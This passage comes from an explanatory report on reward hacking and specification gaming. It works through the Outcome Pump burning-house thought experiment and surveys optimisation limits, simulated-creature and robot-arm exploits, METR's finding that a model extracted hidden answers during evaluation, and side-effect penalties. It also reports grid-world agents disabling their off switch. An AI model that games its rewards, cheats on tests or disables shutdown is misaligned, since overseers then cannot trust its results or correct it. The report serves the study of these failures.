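It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the new one concentrates on things that used to be rare. One practical reason for using it is to keep the model's output coherent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the distribution that is best under such a penalty. If λ sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, then

q(i) ∝ p(i) · exp(λ · R(i))

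This has the same form as the Outcome Pump's rule, with a keep probability proportional to exp(λR).

If the reward is distance in metres, this penalty doesn't work very well in the three-future house. As λ rises, the chance of a rescue climbs to about 41% at λ = 0.085, then falls as an explosion becomes more likely. At λ = 0.2, the probability of an explosion is 99.9%. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas a quantilizer's limit of 1/q applies however high an action scores. The shape of the reward matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for any distance beyond 20 metres and 0 otherwise, a rescue remains 999 times as likely as an explosion for every value of λ.

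*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also shows what a limit on KL divergence can guarantee. If the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, then moving a divergence of *d* from the base changes the average error by at most

M · √(d/2)

This is weak protection against rare disasters. The robot with *q* = 0.1 has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from its base distribution. If the error is 1 for an explosion and 0 for everything else, the average error is the probability of an explosion. The formula allows it to rise by up to 1.07, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. The quantilizer's own limit keeps the probability of an explosion to at most 0.1%.

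A model's distance from its base does not reliably show how dangerous it is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two small changes to a model with three equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator wrongly rewards. The larger change, with a divergence of 0.280 from the base, makes the faulty output less likely and lowers the evaluator's average overestimate from one third to 0.15. The smaller change, with a divergence of 0.013, makes that output more likely and raises the average overestimate to 0.4.

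Another common method is *best-of-n*, in which a model produces *n* answers and a scoring program selects the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a *hacking threshold*, the setting at which the true reward stops rising and begins to fall. In the house, best-of-n means drawing *n* futures from the base distribution and keeping the one with the greatest distance. She stays inside only if all *n* draws leave her there, and the building explodes if even one draw contains an explosion, so

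P(rescue) = 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

This probability is 65% for ten draws and peaks at about 99.2% for 66. With 10,000 draws, the probability of the explosion is 63%. Somebody who knew the true odds could stop at 66, but the distance score keeps rising past that point, so it doesn't show where to stop. The formulas in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also take the true reward as an input, so a designer would need an independent way to measure it, at least on a sample of cases.

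*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post from 2025, applies the burning-house example to modern reinforcement learning. It reviews training methods and finds that they mostly compare actions the model already takes, then shift probability from the worse ones to the better ones. A model might learn this way that gently taking grandma out through the front door is a good action. The post suggests that such training makes a model less likely to do something extremely unexpected in anticipation of a high reward. It calls its own takeaways "uninformed". They apply better to habits acquired in training than to a machine that searches through new plans when the fire starts.

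Experiments with language models give this view some support. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy supplied answers. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own attempts, which biases it towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. In the house example, if success means getting her more than 20 metres away, then of all the distributions that always succeed, the one with the smallest divergence contains a rescue 99.9% of the time. But the experiments measured forgetting, not whether a model would avoid a harmful shortcut that earned more reward than the ordinary solution. Small departures can also add up to a large one if developers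 train in several stages and measure each stage's divergence from the end of the previous stage.

How far developers limit optimisation may depend on how much performance they lose by doing so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect satisficers and quantilizers to be worth that loss, because they restrict a machine's planning on every task, including the many where harder optimisation would do no harm. It is more favourable to *myopic* training, which never rewards a machine for outcomes beyond a short time limit. It cites work in which this method, combined with human approval of individual steps, avoided reward hacking that took several steps to set up. A robot trained this way would gain no reward from opening a gas valve now to cause an explosion in ten minutes. If the explosion could happen at once, the time limit would not help, and preventing it would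 depend on whether the person approving the steps understood what the valve was for.

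## Experiments in which a physical measure was met the wrong way

Nobody has built an Outcome Pump, but since the 1990s researchers have run many programs that score simulated bodies by their position or speed and favour those that score well. Some of these programs selected behaviour that scored highly but that nobody wanted. In several cases this happened even though the program had exact data on every position. In others, the high score came from a misleading image or an error in the simulated physics.

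### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

The oldest cases come from digital evolution. A program generates a population of designs, scores each one with a *fitness function*, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers whose programs surprised them, and compares some of the results to stories about genies that grant wishes too literally.

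In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that controlled their joints. He hoped they would cross land using limbs or snake-like movements, and he measured each one's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

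A rough calculation shows why height paid so well. If a rigid tower of height *h* topples without sliding, its middle lands a distance of h/2 to one side. Its average speed over the ten seconds is then

(h / 2) / 10 = h / 20

so a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. It needs no working legs, and nothing has to control it on the way down.

Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that it lost the energy stored in its initial posture. He didn't have to change how he measured speed. The equivalent in the burning house would be to shut off the gas before pressing Enter, which would remove one source of energy and leave the preference for distance unchanged.

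Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally also tall towers that never moved. If weight is spread evenly, a 7 cm jump raises a 15 cm creature's centre of gravity from 7.5 cm to 14.5 cm, which is still lower than the 15 cm centre of a motionless 30 cm tower.

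Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower gains nothing from this. The new results included some extremely tall creatures that scored nearly ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each one was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first. This swung the foot, which had started as the lowest block, far above the ground, as the fitness function required.

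Both of Krcah's measures describe something that happens in a real jump, but things other than jumping could also cause it. The simulator reported the heights correctly, so a better sensor would not have helped. The numbers alone looked like a breakthrough, and he discovered the problem only by looking at the creatures.

Lehman and colleagues attribute such failures partly to knowledge that experts never think to write down. In another of their cases, an evolved design for an optical system beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. No lens designer would have considered this, so nobody had ruled it out, just as Yudkowsky's user had not ruled out an explosion. Lehman and colleagues also warn that such results look more predictable in hindsight than they were.

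The program bred from the high scorers, so a falling tower could emerge through many small changes that each raised the score. The creatures did not plan to fall over, consult a utility function, or know that speed or height mattered. Like the Outcome Pump, digital evolution selects without planning, so it provides weaker evidence about a machine that would use a world model to work out a new way to move the mother.

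### A brick turned upside down

Reinforcement learning is closer to how engineers train robots today. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and 7.5 seconds for each attempt. A reward for a finished stack taught it nothing by itself, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added smaller rewards for the stages on the way:

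| Stage | What the program checked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is close to the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | One brick is on top of the other | 1 |

Some versions also included rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick, or as the brick approached its place on the stack.

Popov and colleagues based the reward for grasping a brick on the brick's height, without checking the arm's fingers. They reasoned that the height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version, the program calculated the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over. A video that accompanies the paper shows the flip.

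Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify the reference point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick turns over. The case illustrates what they call *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a goal without achieving the intended outcome. A fuller description of success would also have required the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

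This was a failure of the measure. The program received the exact positions of both bricks from the simulator, and the point it measured did rise. One could more narrowly call this a programming error, since a better choice of point might have prevented the flip. But the rule would still have used height as a proxy for a grasp, and a machine might have found another way to raise the brick.

The arm's reward had a cut-off at 3 cm, so the arm gained nothing by raising the brick higher. But a cut-off doesn't help much when the unintended route is also the easiest one to find, and turning a brick over is easier than gripping and lifting it.

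Popov and colleagues describe two other problems with their rewards for intermediate stages. Sometimes the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking it impossible. Sometimes it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The grasp was only a means to something else, like distance from the fire, but the arm was rewarded for maintaining it.

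They corrected these problems, and the trained arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that they could avoid most of the risk by starting some attempts partway through a successful performance. The arm could then learn from the reward for a finished stack alone, without a separate reward for grasping that it could earn in the wrong way.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

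A designer can avoid writing a formula by asking people which behaviour they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the procedure used in the same research. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chooses the one closer to the goal. The program builds a reward function that best explains the choices so far, trains the agent on it, and asks for more comparisons where it is least certain.

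With this method, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation and gave smaller bonuses for height and other movements. The robot trained on the formula also did a backflip, though OpenAI considers it much less elegant. A handwritten physical measure can therefore produce roughly the intended behaviour.

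The human judges did worse on another task, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so on screen it appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, attributes the mistake to the single viewpoint from which people watched. OpenAI corrected it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

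This was a failure of sensing. The judges wanted a grasp and would have rejected those clips if they had known where the hand was. Better depth information solved the problem without changing the goal. In the brick experiment, by contrast, the program already had all the information about the brick's position and rewarded the flip anyway. The hand also did not tamper with its reward channel, since the camera worked normally and the judges' choices reached the program unaltered.

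A score computed from images can fail in a similar way without a human judge. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. He wanted it to explore, so he rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had seen. The agent left its starting room, went outdoors, and then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new combinations on the screen.

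Whidden examined the place where the agent was stuck and found that the flowers there produced new images without the agent reaching any new places. He wanted the agent to visit new places, so he raised the amount of change that counted as new, and it began to explore the rest of the map. A score based on the agent's location would not have counted these images.

### Errors in the simulated physics

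Some high scores depended on events that could not have happened outside the computer. Lehman and colleagues recount several cases, the first two of which come from Sims's work:

| Intended result | What the program produced | Error that made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that swim | They twitched small body parts and shot through the water | Calculation errors built up during fast movements and added energy |
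| Creatures that jump | They knocked the corners of two body parts together and flew into the air | The code for collisions had a bug |
| Soft robots that travel over the ground | They shrank to a few cells, vibrated and drifted along | The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies, so they sank into the floor and it pushed them out |
| A controller that brakes a landing aircraft gently | It applied enormous forces and got a perfect score | The number for the force became too large to store and rolled over to zero |
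| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms occupied the same point | The physicists' energy model did not exclude this |

The measure itself may have been reasonable in these cases. Robert Feldt, who worked on the aircraft problem, wanted low stress on the plane and its pilot, and his program rewarded low stress. But the simulator calculated zero stress for a controller that would have applied enormous force to a real aircraft. The same measure would not have rewarded that controller if it had been tested on real aircraft.

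These cases are less like Yudkowsky's story than the falling towers are, because the mother in the story travels through the air by ordinary physics. Krakovna and colleagues still argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators, because a machine that uses them is exploiting assumptions the designer never thought to question. In their example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough machine could discover that it does.

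Most of the faults in these experiments were easy to correct. Sims added a settling period and patched his simulator, OpenAI drew lines on a picture, and Whidden changed a threshold. They could rerun the programs as often as they liked, and no failed attempt hurt anyone. But in the carbon project, after the physicists patched their energy model, the program found low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The user outside the burning building has only one attempt, so even a simple correction would come too late.

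### Rewards written by language models

In a system called Eureka, a language model writes several versions of a robot's reward function as computer code, and the system trains a simulated robot on each. The model then uses statistics from the training to revise the best version. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka used GPT-4 to write rewards as good as those of human experts in 83% of 29 environments.

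A robot can achieve a high success rate while behaving in the wrong way. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package instead. The benchmark counts any attempt that gets the package close enough to the target as a success, so a throw can qualify. Eureka revises its rewards using numbers, without observing how the robot moved.

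Lee and colleagues built an alternative, the Reward Design Agent (RDA). It divides the instruction into stages, and a model that can interpret video checks whether the robot completed each one. The model describes what went wrong and revises the code based on that description. Lee and colleagues tested both systems, using GPT-5 in each, on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. They compared the results with human-written rewards for the same benchmarks.

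| Who or what wrote the reward | Following instructions, tabletop | Success, tabletop | Following instructions, humanoid | Success, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka almost matched RDA on the tabletop tasks. On the longer humanoid tasks, the two had similar success rates, but RDA's robots followed the instructions much more closely. The human-written rewards did worst, so these results are not evidence that language models introduced a problem people had already solved.

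The figures for following instructions are average ratings, not rates of misbehaviour. The model GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each trained robot, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. Eureka's 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that its robots broke the instructions 53% of the time. A robot that fell over before reaching the package might also get a low rating. The comparison may also slightly favour RDA, because a different model from GPT-4.1's developer judged videos to guide RDA's revisions.

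The package task shows how a robot can complete a task well before it does so in the intended way. One of RDA's early rewards led to complete success, but the rating for following instructions was only 0.30. The humanoid was leaning on the box with its torso and pushing it along. The model noticed the weak contact between hands and box, and changed the reward for forward movement to

forward movement × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

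where min means the smaller of the two. The humanoid now earned nothing for moving the box unless both hands touched it. After further revisions the rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

Multiplying works differently from adding another term with its own weight. Suppose the user outside the burning house multiplied distance by the mother's health, *H*, on a scale from 0 for dead to 1 for unhurt:

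U = |x − c| · H

Under the new rule, a fatal explosion would score 0 however far it threw her. But an explosion that seriously injured her could still score higher than a safe rescue if it threw her far enough. One that threw her 200 metres and left her with a health of 0.2 would score 40, while a rescue that moved her 30 metres unhurt would score 30.

Most of RDA's improvement came from analyzing video of the robot. Adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 on two representative tasks. Krcah had also discovered his somersaulting poles by watching them. Video didn't prevent every problem. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket, much as the arm in 2017 had held on to its brick.

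### How often it happens

Collections of anecdotes can't answer this question because nobody counted the experiments in which the measure worked. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprising results and chose 32 cases from the 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but this estimate covers only surprises, not all experiments.

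In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) applied automatic detectors to 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated bodies. The detectors looked for six categories of failure, from specification gaming to wireheading. He found that the frequency of failure depended on how often the agent received rewards and how well these matched the true objective, with a large effect of 1.24 standard deviations.

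A single rate for such a mixture would be hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about language models, argues against combining different mechanisms of reward hacking into one figure. A good report would state what it counts as one case, how many independent runs it includes, how researchers decided whether each run was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. These requirements also make sense for robots. Lee and colleagues' average ratings are useful for comparing methods of writing rewards, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how often a humanoid will throw the package.

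A low rate might also mean only that the machine hasn't found the loophole. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted flaws in the rewards for three simulated bodies. Random movements were unlikely to trigger the flaws, because the simulated arm had to stay in one place for several frames and the other two bodies needed a particular combination of speed and posture. Krakovna and colleagues expect a very good learning algorithm to find intricate solutions that a poorer one would miss. A measure that worked with one robot might therefore fail with another that learns better.

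Whether an agent meets a measure in an unintended way also depends on its surroundings. In a boat-racing game that Dharna and colleagues discuss, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon, so a failure rate for that reward would apply only to that racetrack.

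Dharna and colleagues argue that recent general-purpose models have not removed these problems and can make them worse. A software evaluation shows how much results can depend on what counts as success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

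| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

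These tasks involve software rather than physical movement, and a language model's cheating may have different causes from a creature's fall. But the scoring problem is similar, because a test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a model that copied it. METR could examine the runs afterwards and decide which to reject.

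## Prohibitions, vetoes and penalties for side effects

The user outside the burning building has only one attempt, so they have to fix the request before pressing Enter. They could forbid particular events, keep the power to reject a bad result, or penalise the machine for changing more of the world than the rescue requires.

### Forbidding the explosion

In Yudkowsky's essay, the user tries a ban by setting a reset probability close to 1 for every future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. The building stays in one piece, but the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

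This follows from the Outcome Pump's reset rule. A ban makes the pump almost certain to reset the banned futures, but it leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose that under the distance rule the chance of an explosion is 99%, the chance of a fatal fall is 0.9%, and the chance of a rescue is 0.1%. With explosions banned, the fall is still nine times as likely as the rescue, so she falls to her death 90% of the time.

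The ban helps in this example because it makes a rescue a hundred times more likely. One reader of the essay said he hoped he would use the device if there were no other way to get her out, since removing even some of the bad outcomes might be better than letting her burn. But the user learns about the fall only after it has happened, and banning falls too would again favour the most likely of the remaining futures.

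Yudkowsky calls this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site he helped create, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin, so its programmers penalize this by 100 points. The AI switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list of penalized drugs. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, to pay people to do it, and to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. After each ban it seems to behave well, until it becomes capable enough to find another option. Eventually the programmers can no longer edit it, and it considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

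In symbols, the machine has a utility function Uᵢ, and its best available option is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty, Pᵢ, which is negative for the options they mean to exclude:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

When the machine gains more options, its new best option tends to be very similar to the banned behaviour, changed just enough to avoid the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on GreaterWrong, points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, and that similar behaviour is likely to score highly for the same reasons. For example, an explosion and a fall both get a body out of a building quickly without anyone carrying it.

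### When a list of bans is enough

Yudkowsky doubts that such a list would ever be complete. His parody of a perfect wish also has to forbid making the walls crumble, because without walls the mother would no longer be inside a building. He compares the user to a programmer who teaches a computer arithmetic one fact at a time, first that 15 + 15 = 30, then that 15 + 16 = 31. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother in it because they foresee that she would die, not because they have memorized a rule against it. A ban records one such judgement but not the reasoning that produced it, so a complete list would become the table of judgements on every possible future that he warns about.

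But a short list of bans can be enough if the designer can check every option. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants a program to avoid the centre can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. Chess has too many positions to check, but a program that scores only the result of the game needs no bans. Arbital contrasts this with a poor chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, the program may well throw the queen onto the left edge.

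A rescue robot that can only walk, open doors and carry people might need only a few bans. The list would be adequate until somebody gave the robot a new tool or a better planner. The user could also ban a result instead of a route, by ruling out every future in which the mother dies. This ban covers the explosion, the fall and causes of death that nobody has thought of, as long as the machine can tell whether she is alive. It doesn't cover burns or broken bones that she survives, or harm to the firemen.

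Arbital recommends listing what the machine may do instead of what it may not do. A robot allowed to use only the stairs and the front door can't light the gas. It also can't use a ladder if the stairs have collapsed, even if that would be the best way to save her.

A commenter on the Arbital entry accepted most of the argument but thought it showed something broader. He considered any design that maximises an explicit formula and then rules out a few bad solutions to be "totally doomed", and expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky argued that those designs would probably also end up searching a large space of options for the best one, and so would have the same problem. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone will have to build a maximiser, rather than about whether bans work on one.

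### The Regret Button

The Outcome Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. The device gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. After the explosion, the user starts to reach for the button, but a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them first. Because the button was never pressed and the mother is far from the building's centre, the device keeps this future.

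The veto removes the futures in which the user objects. It leaves those in which the user is satisfied and those in which the user can't object. The effect depends on how common these are, as two sets of invented figures show:

| Future | First case, before the veto | First case, after | Second case, before the veto | Second case, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 98.4% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
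| Bad, and the user presses the button | 39% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Bad, and the user can't press it | 1% | 1.6% | 1% | 90.9% |

(The table treats the reset as certain whenever the user presses the button.)

If *G* is the probability of a good future before the veto and *D* is the probability of a bad one in which the user can't press the button, the chance of a good result after the veto is

G / (G + D)

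This formula doesn't include the futures that the user would have rejected. The veto gives a better than even chance of success only if good outcomes are more common than outcomes in which something disables the user. For a 99% chance, they must be 99 times as common. In the second case, the veto raises the chance that something disables the user from 1% to 90.9%, although nobody gave the device a goal of harming the user.

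A veto can still correct a badly chosen score. In the earlier example with three futures and a strong preference for distance, the explosion had a probability of 99.4% and the rescue only 0.6%. If one explosion in 1,000 disables the user, adding the veto raises the chance of a rescue to about 86%. If one in ten does, the chance rises to only about 6%. The veto therefore works better when the user is far enough away that an explosion is unlikely to disable them.

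Even a user who isn't crushed might fail to press the button, because they faint, the button breaks, or the mother looks safe when she isn't. A robot that could plan would also have a reason to cause these failures if it expected to lose points whenever the user pressed the button.

One response is to score the user's ability to press the button as well as whether they press it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with five separate values in strict order of priority: deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and finally the task. Success at the task can't make up for a loss on any of the values above it. A future in which a beam crushes the user would rank badly because the user would lose access to the button. The truthfulness value would discourage a robot from deceiving the user, though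 a user can also be mistaken without anyone having lied.

Another response is to veto an action before the machine takes it, using a check called a *shield*, so that the veto doesn't depend on the user surviving the result. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses such a veto. It also describes a proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky that capable systems learn to recognise plans that risk violating people's negative rights, roughly their rights not to be harmed by others. The systems would refrain from carrying out those plans, whatever their other goals. This would exclude many more plans than a ban on explosions, but it depends on the machine having learned the right class of plans and correctly predicting which plans belong to it.

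### Measuring a change to the world

A *side effect* is a change to the world that the goal neither asks for nor forbids. Designers could try to discourage all side effects at once by subtracting a penalty for change from the machine's reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the usual reason for this: people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so avoiding large changes is a rough substitute for knowing what they value. If *b* is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far the present state *s* differs from it, and λ is the weight of the penalty, the machine maximises

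R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Unlike a ban, a penalty for side effects allows some change if the task is valuable enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent asked to make an omelette. If the agent must never do anything irreversible, it can't make the omelette because it can't break the eggs. With a suitable penalty, it would break the eggs but still walk around a vase in its way.

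One could measure change by asking whether the agent can return to the baseline. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*, which asks how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and, with discounting, lower the longer the journey takes. For a world with *N* states, the penalty is

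d = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over every state *y*. If an agent in a world of 100 states pushes a box into a corner and permanently loses access to 40 of them, with no effect on the others, its penalty is 0.4. States that become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which they generate at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could earn on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

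R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The extra goals are used to measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve, and the agent doesn't pursue them. Spilling paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, probably including whatever the designers really want. In one test, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid the side effect.

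Both methods need a baseline. The simplest is the *starting state*, the world as the agent found it. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could cause one particular side effect that its main reward did not cover.

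| Agent | Leaves the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back in danger | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
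| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. An agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues call putting it back *offsetting*. In their tests, relative reachability avoided offsetting under this baseline if the measure ignored how long it takes to get from one state to another, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so brought no penalty to offset.

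Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues put a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a hungry person at the end. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents that used relative reachability or AUP with this baseline took the dish off the belt to preserve it.

In the off-switch test, the episode ends early unless the agent disables the switch. An agent that has shut down can't achieve its extra goals, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain compared with doing nothing. AUP penalises gains as well as losses for this reason. The version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, as did a version that penalised both but had no model for looking several steps ahead.

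Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how much the agent disturbed existing green patterns. This time AUP used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while exploring at random.

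| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary training | Reward, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state did better than AUP on side effects in some of the static tasks. But when new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. The AUP agent stopped moving altogether when its penalty's weight was too high.

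### The penalty in the burning house

If a rescue robot does nothing, the mother dies. Measured against doing nothing, her death is therefore no change and her survival is a large one. For a simple calculation, suppose the robot has one extra goal, worth 1 if she is alive and 0 if she is dead:

| Compared with | Rescue, gains and losses | Explosion, gains and losses | Rescue, losses only | Explosion, losses only |
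|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state, when she is alive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doing nothing, after which she is dead | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AUP counts both gains and losses, so on this measure it penalises the rescue but not the explosion. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it penalises neither. Destroying the building would add little to the penalty, since the fire would have destroyed it anyway. Both methods would penalise the explosion mainly for damage that the fire would not have done, such as damage to the houses next door.

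Choosing a heavier penalty does not solve this. In the earlier figures, she starts 5 metres from the building's centre, a rescue takes her to 30 metres and an explosion throws her to 100. Let *Dᵣ* be the amount of change that the penalty attributes to the rescue, and *Dₑ* the amount it attributes to the explosion. The robot prefers the rescue to the explosion if

λ · (Dₑ − Dᵣ) > 70

and it prefers the rescue to doing nothing if

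λ · Dᵣ < 25

A penalty weight can satisfy both conditions only if Dₑ is more than 3.8 times Dᵣ. If the rescue and the explosion count as similar amounts of change, a low weight leads to the explosion and a high weight leaves her in the fire.

The robot might also undo the rescue, as the agents did with the vase. Suppose it earns 50 points once for getting her out, then loses 3 points for every step in which she is alive when she would otherwise have been dead. If 20 such steps remain and it leaves her safely on the pavement, it loses 60 points and ends with −10. If it carries her back into the fire right after collecting the reward, it keeps most of the 50 points.

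### Other baselines and their costs

The starting state gives the right answers in the table, but a robot that used it would also have a reason to prevent changes that other people make. It might stop a fire crew from breaking down the front door, for example.

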